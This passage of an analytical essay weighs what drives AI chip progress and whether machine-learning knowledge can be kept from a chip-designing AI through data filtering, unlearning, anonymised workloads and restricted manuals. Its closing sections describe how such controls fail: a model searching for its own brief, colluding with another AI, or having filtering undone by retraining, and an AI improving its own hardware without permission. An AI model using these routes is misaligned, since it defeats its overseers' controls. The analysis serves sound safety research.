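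Part of the difference arises because Dally measured manufacturing's contribution in performance per watt, which leaves out performance gained by drawing more power. But power can't explain the whole difference, because Epoch AI also found that the energy efficiency of 32-bit arithmetic on machine learning chips doubled every three years, or 16-fold over 12 years. Epoch AI's data start in 2010, when shrinking transistors may still have brought larger gains, and engineers presumably also improved the circuits in ways that Dally's list doesn't separate out.

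If general improvements contributed a 20- to 37-fold gain, they account for 35% to 42% of the 5,000-fold total on a logarithmic scale, instead of 21%. Even this may be too low, because much of the B200's silicon goes to matrix units, and a designer who left those out could have fitted in more ordinary multipliers. But AI companies' spending helped pay for such a large and power-hungry chip, and without that demand, general-purpose GPUs might have improved more slowly.

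The comparison with 64-bit arithmetic also depends heavily on the chip. In the GB300 of 2025, NVIDIA cut 64-bit speed to about 1.3 trillion operations per second, roughly the speed of the K20X 13 years earlier. NVIDIA did this to use the space for other circuits, not because manufacturing had gotten worse. It could do so because most of its customers now run neural networks.

### Graphics chips as accidental AI hardware

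The deep learning boom began on GPUs that, according to Dally, NVIDIA had designed for graphics and scientific computing. Graphics requires similar calculations on millions of independent points of an image, and the matrix products in a neural network also consist of millions of similar, independent calculations.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009) that a GPU trained large networks up to 70 times faster than a dual-core CPU. A network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks. That comparison probably overstates the GPU's advantage. A year later, a group at Intel carefully tuned 14 programs for both kinds of processor and found the GPU only 2.5 times as fast on average. Intel sold CPUs and had an interest in this result, but early studies did often compare well-tuned GPU code with ordinary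 CPU code.

The best-known result came in 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights, on two GTX 580 cards, which NVIDIA sold for video games. AlexNet won that year's main image recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Their paper gives the training time as five to six days, although Dally remembers about two weeks. If CPUs were between 2.5 and 70 times slower, two of them would have needed between two weeks and a year.

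Dally thinks computing power was the missing ingredient, because the algorithms had existed since the 1980s and large sets of images since the late 2000s. He may overstate its role, since he works for the company that sold the GPUs and researchers had also improved their training methods. Still, people who were trying to improve computer graphics made a large contribution to AI without intending to.

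Chip designers who know nothing about machine learning can still help AI, as long as programmers who do understand it adapt the networks to the hardware. Each GTX 580 graphics card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, for example, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split AlexNet between two cards and let them exchange data only at certain layers.

### Training a language model on Fugaku

Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, offers a more recent test. The research institute RIKEN and the company Fujitsu designed it mainly for scientific simulations. In May 2024, a group of Japanese universities, institutes and companies released Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion weights. They had trained it on 380 billion tokens using 13,824 of Fugaku's 158,976 general-purpose processors.

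This training took about 3 × 10²² operations, at six operations per weight per token. Each of Fugaku's processors can do about 6.8 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 13.5 trillion with 16 bits. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion with 16 bits. The 13,824 processors equal between 93 and 187 H100s in peak arithmetic.

So training a language model on general-purpose processors is possible, but very wasteful. The team also had to rewrite much of the software, and reported that this made matrix multiplication six times as fast and communication three times as fast.

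The gap is much smaller for memory. Each processor reads about 1 terabyte per second, roughly a third of the H100's rate, and its 32 gigabytes of memory can hold the model's 26 gigabytes of 16-bit weights. Generating a token requires reading all the weights, which takes 25 milliseconds, so one processor could generate at most 39 tokens per second for a single user. An H100 could generate at most 129, about 3.3 times as many, although it is 74 to 148 times faster at arithmetic. Both limits ignore the KV cache.

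That bandwidth was meant for scientific simulations, such as those of weather or fluids, which often do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. Generating text has the same problem. Fugaku's design did take some account of machine learning, though, since Fujitsu gave the processor 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic partly for AI.

### Why bandwidth carries over so well

NVIDIA has in effect run an experiment on the value of memory. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 and does arithmetic at the same speed, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and SemiAnalysis lists its bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. The table shows the theoretical limits for LLaMA 2-13B with 16-bit weights and texts of 8,192 tokens:

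| | H100 | H200 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that fit in memory | 8 | 17 | 2.1× |
| Data read to add a token to every text | 80 GB | 140 GB | 1.8× |
| Time to read it | 24 ms | 29 ms | 1.2× |
| Tokens per second, all texts | about 340 | about 580 | 1.7× |
| Tokens per second, one text alone | 102 | 147 | 1.4× |

Doubling the H100's arithmetic speed instead would not have changed any of these limits, because memory bandwidth limits how fast the chip generates text. The people who designed the faster memory didn't need to know about machine learning.

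The same calculation changes the result of Dally's breakdown. For a single user, speed is limited to the memory bandwidth divided by the bytes the chip reads per token. From the K20X to the B200, bandwidth rose 32-fold, and moving from 32-bit to 4-bit weights cut the bytes per token eightfold. The limit therefore rose 256-fold for any model small enough to fit on the older chip. On the logarithmic scale, faster memory accounts for 63% of this gain, low precision for 38%, and matrix instructions for almost none.

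This applies only to generating text for a few users. Training and reading long prompts depend much more on arithmetic, so Dally's five factors describe them better. A server with many users falls in between.

General improvements in memory have also been uneven. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* notes that GPU bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation, while latency, the wait before the first byte arrives, hasn't improved at all. Each wait is short, but a model has to go through dozens of layers one after another for every token. As the time spent reading the weights shrinks, these waits take up a larger share of the total time.

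### Packaging, links and transistors

Most of the bandwidth comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips next to the processor. AMD and the memory maker SK Hynix developed it for graphics, and AMD first sold it in a gaming card in 2015. HBM uses thousands of short, slow wires, which can carry more data for less energy than a few long, fast ones, whatever the data is for.

Manufacturers fit that many wires by mounting the processor and memory on a shared piece of silicon. Xilinx had already used this kind of packaging to build large reconfigurable chips from several small ones. It also helped NVIDIA double the silicon in the B200. Factory equipment limits the size of a single chip, so NVIDIA joined two maximum-size chips with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second.

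Links between packages matter most for training. Dally estimates that the computation needed to train a leading model grew 10-million-fold from 2012 to about 2024. A single GPU became 5,000 times as fast, and he attributes the remaining factor of 2,000 to using many GPUs at once. That probably overstates the chips' contribution, because the 5,000 figure assumes sparse 4-bit arithmetic, which hardly anyone used for training, and because training runs also became longer. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 27% of the growth in training computation came from better chips, while about 40% came from using more chips and 33% from running them for longer.

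Thousands of chips are of little use for training if they can't exchange results quickly. In Epoch AI's data, PCI Express, the standard connection inside computers, rose from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023. NVIDIA's NVLink reached 900 on the H100, and Dally gives 1,800 for the B200. An engineer could see the need for faster links from a record of the traffic, without knowing machine learning. NVIDIA's switches can also add up numbers from several GPUs as they pass through, which Dally says halves the communication. Scientific programs on supercomputers need the same kind of sum.

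Better transistors help every part of the chip, but they no longer help much. Dally points out that going from a 28-nanometre process to a 4-nanometre one brought only a threefold gain, although the names suggest a sevenfold one. He calls the names "a little bit made up", since the spacing of the wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

Some improvements to general-purpose processors do little for AI accelerators. For instance, better branch prediction would not have helped the first TPU, which has no branch predictor.

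### Recent trends

Independent data suggest that AI chips improve more slowly than Dally's chart implies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a chip's machine learning performance has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. At that rate, performance would grow about 280-fold in 12 years, far less than the 5,000-fold in Dally's chart. Dally compares chips in their fastest modes, including the narrowest number format and sparsity, while Epoch AI fits a trend to many chips. This difference in method may explain much of the gap.

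Another Epoch AI measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as wide doesn't raise a chip's score. This makes it closer to what a designer could achieve without changing the number format. By this measure, Epoch AI finds the GB300 roughly 200 times as fast as the P100, a GPU from 2016, and about 37 times as good value for money. Part of that gain comes from matrix instructions, which the P100 lacked.

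From 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar, adjusted for the number of bits, rose by about 49% a year. NVIDIA's chips already had matrix units when that period began, so adding those units explains much less of this growth than of earlier growth, and general improvements probably account for more. The growth estimate ranges from 36% to 66% and relies on peak speeds and uncertain prices.

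The total memory bandwidth of AI chips is growing even faster, by 4.1-fold a year, Epoch AI estimates. Most of that growth comes from making more chips, not better ones. The chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

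Engineers could achieve this growth without understanding neural networks, but it probably depended on money from AI. AI chips used over 90% of all HBM production in 2025, and the memory makers' other customers could not have paid for an expansion on that scale.

General improvements may make up a larger share of future progress, because the other sources are running out. Epoch AI thinks chipmakers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, since formats can hardly shrink below 4 bits. There is also little left to gain from matrix instructions. Dally puts their overhead on current GPUs at 11% of the energy spent on arithmetic, so removing it entirely would save only a tenth of the two combined.

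Dally is more optimistic about specialised improvements. In his 2024 slides, he forecasts another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a further 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and more specialised models. A designer without machine learning knowledge could work on data movement, but would need someone else to test the new number formats and invent the models.

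## Can machine learning knowledge be kept from an AI that designs chips?

An AI that could work on data movement, packaging and circuits, but not on number formats or models, would still be useful for designing chips. To build one, a developer would have to keep knowledge of machine learning out of it. The idea of controlling an AI by limiting what it knows is more than ten years old, but the best-known proposals involve withholding subjects other than machine learning.

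### What Drexler and Hubinger proposed

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, starts from AI systems that can already build better AI systems, but whose contents nobody can inspect. MDL stands for minimum description length. The plan has four steps:

1. Have the system write the smallest program that can still learn as well as it does. Facts take up space and are easy to teach again, so the smallest learner should leave most of them out.
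2. Teach each copy of this learner one narrow subject, using material that people have checked.
3. Start every task from the same saved copy, so that the specialist doesn't accumulate information from its work.
4. Combine the specialists into larger systems.

Drexler's examples of such specialists include "computer architects", who would not need to know about language, politics or geophysics. But he expects the learner to retain knowledge from the formal sciences, which include mathematics, statistics and computer science. The proposal does not ban knowledge of machine learning, and a ban would fit the first step badly because the learner must be able to improve AI. A developer could still leave machine learning out of the architect's lessons.

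In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal computations to make sure they didn't involve anything else. This would withhold knowledge of people, to make the model less able to deceive them, but it wouldn't withhold machine learning, which is a branch of science and engineering. Hubinger worried that technology from a STEM AI might make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any safer. A better AI chip is an example of such technology.

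Two policy proposals come closer to a ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an international agreement could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research. RTL is also code, so the limit would probably make a model worse at designing chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that would restrict people from doing machine learning research and, as a separate item, from designing faster or more efficient AI chips. The treaty would not limit what an AI may know.

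Drexler also distinguishes between knowledge that a learner can work out and knowledge that it has to be given. No amount of intelligence will produce a Chinese dictionary from nothing. Machine learning includes both kinds. A good mathematician could rediscover how to calculate gradients, which takes only the chain rule from calculus, but couldn't deduce that language models still work with 4-bit weights or that transformers would displace RNNs. People learned those facts by experiment. The designer of an AI chip most needs to be told facts of this second kind, so a developer could try to withhold them without making the AI forget calculus. But they could still reach the AI through its training text, its instructions, its evaluator, or the existing designs and manuals it works from.

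### Removing the subject from the training text

The obvious approach is to delete text about machine learning from the AI's training data. A chip designer could probably do without most papers on how to train a network. Papers on AI hardware are harder to deal with because they cover both chip design and machine learning. At the 2016 International Symposium on Computer Architecture, nine of the 57 papers (16%) were on neural network accelerators. That was a year before the first transformer, and the share is almost certainly much higher now.

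The AI can learn from these papers why 8-bit multipliers are good enough, but if the developer deletes them, the AI also loses much of the recent work on matrix units, on-chip memory and links between chips. Older papers on systolic arrays would remain, but they describe the technology of the 1980s.

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of the hazardous biology texts in a test, but only 44% of the texts it flagged were hazardous. A machine learning filter with the same error rates would have removed about 20 of the 57 papers at the 2016 conference, including 11 that were not about machine learning. The real number could be higher or lower, since a filter's precision depends on the collection it searches.

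One remedy is to delete parts of documents instead of whole documents. Suppose a paper contains the sentence "The 4-bit multipliers feed a 32-bit adder, because language models tolerate rounded weights but not rounded sums." A filter could keep the first half, which describes a circuit, and delete the second. The AI would still learn that someone had built 4-bit multipliers, but not why.

### Models that never learned a subject

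Researchers have tested such filters mostly on biology and medicine. In the largest of these experiments, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To remove biology that might help someone make a weapon, a program flagged documents containing two or more suspicious terms. The strong filter deleted all the flagged documents, 8.4% of those in the main part of training. A weaker version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the last part of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

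The filtered models knew much less of the dangerous biology, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated subjects. Their ignorance lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. However, these results come from multiple-choice questions, and even the unfiltered model was weak, because the researchers stopped training once it answered about half of the standard test correctly.

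In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared deleting whole documents from training data with deleting individual tokens. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but had no visible effect on more distant subjects.

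Shilov's group tried to make removal less dependent on accurate labels. They reserved some of a network's neurons and attention heads for biology and let articles labelled as biology change only those. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Biology articles that the classifier had missed also tended to change mostly the reserved weights, so labelling errors did less harm than they did with filtering. In a test on a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, the method slowed the learning of other subjects by 6%. It might suit machine learning, where many documents would be hard to label.

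The most recent experiment, in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), compares four methods on one task. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows their results for a model with about a billion weights. The middle columns give the increase in loss on test questions compared with an unfiltered model, so higher numbers indicate less knowledge. The last column shows how much medical text the model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered one.

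| Method | Loss on medicine | Loss on biology | Medical text needed to catch up (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Deleting tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Deleting documents, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Deleting documents and suppressing medicine during training | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Unlearning here means changing a trained model so that it loses its knowledge of a subject. It damaged the model's medical knowledge the most, but the damage was easy to undo. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers current unlearning techniques insufficient.

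The biology column matters most for chip design. Biology is the subject most closely related to medicine, and Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep it. When they only deleted documents, biology was still harmed about a third as much as medicine. With suppression, it was harmed a seventh as much. Computer architecture, which a chip-designing AI is supposed to be good at, is one of the subjects most closely related to machine learning, so removing machine learning could harm it too.

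Even the best result in the last column, two million tokens, is only about 0.01% of the text the model was trained on, or some 200 research papers of 10,000 tokens each. Anyone with access to the weights could collect that many papers on machine learning in an afternoon. The model still remained worse at medical questions than one whose training text had only had documents deleted, so training on the added text didn't restore everything. Results also vary a lot between experiments. In Shilov's tests, a model trained on strictly filtered text needed 92 million tokens to catch up.

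None of these experiments removed knowledge of machine learning, so we don't know whether their results would apply to it. O'Brien's group suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training text. It is a precise fact that 4-bit weights work, but it appears in papers, manuals, news stories, software documentation and code comments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that advanced systems may learn things that nobody explicitly trained them on.

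Testing whether this knowledge can be kept out would be slow, because each attempt means training another model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on training data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Removing a capability can also conflict with a company's commercial interests, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which gives the example of coding, a skill that is valuable to customers but also useful for cyberattacks.

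### Hiding the application in the brief

If the filtering worked, the AI's users would still have to avoid teaching it machine learning in their instructions. Chip companies already have some practice at this, because customers often don't want to share their software with them.

One solution is to test chips on a stand-in for the real program. A company that can't see its customers' models can use the public models in MLPerf, the industry benchmark. Workload cloning hides more from the designer. In *Performance Cloning* (2006), Joshi, Eeckhout and colleagues measured a program's instruction mix, branches, memory accesses and dependencies between instructions, then generated an artificial program with similar statistics. The clone makes a processor work in much the same way as the original but computes nothing meaningful, so a chip designer can use it without learning what the customer's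 program does.

For AI systems there is Chakra, a standard format for recordings of a running program. Sridharan, Heo and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and the industry group MLCommons has taken it up. A Chakra trace is a graph of computations, memory accesses and messages between chips, with arrows to show which steps have to wait for others. The designers also proposed generating artificial traces that resemble real ones without giving away a company's secrets. A simplified and anonymised trace of one attention head, with keys of 128 numbers and 8,192 tokens in the cache, might look like this:

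```
step  operation                     sizes                           waits for
1     matrix product                1 × 128   by   128 × 8,192      -
2     exponentials, divide by sum   1 × 8,192                       1
3     matrix product                1 × 8,192   by   8,192 × 128    2
```

The two products take 4.2 million operations and read 4.2 million bytes at 16 bits per number, so an engineer can see that this program needs more memory bandwidth, not more multipliers. But the trace contains no values, so the engineer can't tell from it, or from any other workload description, whether 4 bits per number would be enough.

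Cloning and traces therefore show that a designer can do a lot without seeing the application. But the engineers who use Chakra traces usually know that the traces come from neural networks, so this doesn't show that a designer can work without machine learning knowledge.

Without the details, the designer can't judge the workload itself. A designer who sees only the trace has to treat every step as necessary and has no reason to ask whether the model's developers could easily drop a step or make an array smaller. But even a designer trained on filtered text could learn from a full brief that the chip is for a neural network and that 4-bit weights are acceptable.

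### Keeping it out of the evaluator

An evaluator that measures only speed, power and area reveals little about machine learning. But the developer then has to fix the number formats in advance, because otherwise the AI will pick the narrowest. With the formats fixed, the AI can't save energy by rounding.

If the developer adds an accuracy test, the AI can find the tolerance by experiment, much as the *DeepInfer-Mac* script did with 120 measurements. If each test only passes or fails, 120 results fit in 15 bytes, and no text filter would catch them.

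Restarting the AI from a saved copy, as Drexler proposes, would limit the damage because the AI would forget the answers before its next task. But it would also forget everything else it had learned, such as which layouts had failed. Drexler suggests that engineering systems could avoid this by sharing a catalogue of successful designs. In chip design, that catalogue would soon contain many 4-bit multipliers, which could reveal some of what the AI was meant to forget.

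### Existing designs and manuals

Engineers usually reuse older circuits when they design a chip, and they read the manuals of the chips that theirs has to work with or replace. A manual for a current GPU describes matrix instructions for 4-bit numbers, so anyone who reads it learns that customers find such numbers useful.

A developer could delete the comments from old designs and replace informative names with random ones. This would hide words such as "attention", but not the structure of the circuits. A large grid of 4-bit multipliers next to a unit that computes exponentials would still be recognisable. An AI with no knowledge of neural networks could copy both, and so benefit from the machine learning knowledge that went into the original designs.

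The stricter option is to withhold the designs and manuals altogether. The AI would then have to redesign circuits that already work, and it couldn't make its chip compatible with existing software, because engineers wrote that software for particular instructions. Reusing designs saves a lot of time, as it probably did when Verkor's agent modified an existing network switch.

### Would withholding the knowledge make much difference?

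The main argument for withholding machine learning knowledge is that it prevents hardware-software co-design. A designer without this knowledge can build a good chip for a given model, but can't suggest a different model that would run better on a different chip. It could ask people to test its ideas, but if it has to compare 1,000 pairs of chips and models, the people training and judging each model will be the bottleneck. They could automate this work, but the automated evaluator would then contain the machine learning knowledge that was withheld from the designer.

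The counterargument is that people can supply whatever knowledge is missing in a short brief. Verkor's instructions for VerTQ were about a page long and specified the compression method and the number of bits. The results on filtered models partly support this argument. O'Brien's group wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, although they had never learned the subject. But the questions only required them to find a fact in a passage, while designing a chip requires a model to use the fact.

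Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a closer test. They used unlearning to make three models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, forget 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time. They then gave each model programming problems that it could solve quickly enough only with the forgotten algorithm or something equally good. The models could run their code, submit solutions and get feedback. In some trials they also got a hint, either a general idea of the approach or an explanation of every step in plain language. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded:

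| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30% | 39% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7% | 13% | 47% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35% | 41% | 73% |

General hints added only 5 to 9 percentage points. Replacing them with step-by-step hints added about 33 more for every model. One of the forgotten algorithms, Strassen's method, multiplies large matrices with fewer multiplications than usual. No model recovered it from a general hint. With step-by-step hints, Gemma succeeded in 88% of its attempts, but the smaller Qwen models succeeded in only 25% and 0%.

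Unlearning may have left traces of the algorithms in the models, so they might have done worse if they had never seen the algorithms. But these models are small, and a frontier system might need less help. Names also seem to matter. Preventing a model from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning, reduced its success rate by 19–39%. This fits Sharan and colleagues' finding that an agent designed worse chips when it saw anonymous variables instead of named parts.

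If chip design works in a similar way, a brief can restore any technique that its author can explain in detail. That includes most of what makes current AI chips fast. Block scaling, attention without the table of scores, and shared keys and values are all public, and an engineer could explain each in a page or two without mentioning neural networks. But a brief can't restore the ability to invent the next technique, because its author would need to have invented it already. Withholding machine learning knowledge would therefore do little to stop an AI from building good versions of today's accelerators, but it could slow the joint redesign of chips and models.

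Even that effect could disappear if the designer worked with another AI that knew machine learning. The two could do co-design by exchanging array sizes, bit widths and test scores. Drexler warns more generally that people could combine safe specialists into a risky system. The separation would still have some value, since people could read the messages between the two systems, and a table of bit widths is easier to check than the inside of a neural network.

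Whether the restriction works also depends on whom it is meant to stop. A company that wants a faster AI chip employs people who can put the missing machine learning knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien's group made their models ignore facts in the prompt by combining filtering with circuit-breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject. But this defence failed when someone could both retrain the model and give it the relevant passage, as a company with its own copy could.

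An AI that tried to design better hardware for itself without permission would have nobody to write the brief. With a search tool, however, it could write its own brief. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a filtered subject from a few examples found by searching. To prevent this, the developer would have to block the AI's access to outside documents or filter them too. Almost every chip project requires up-to-date data sheets, factory design rules and software manuals, so a strict filter would also make the AI worse at designing chips unrelated to AI.
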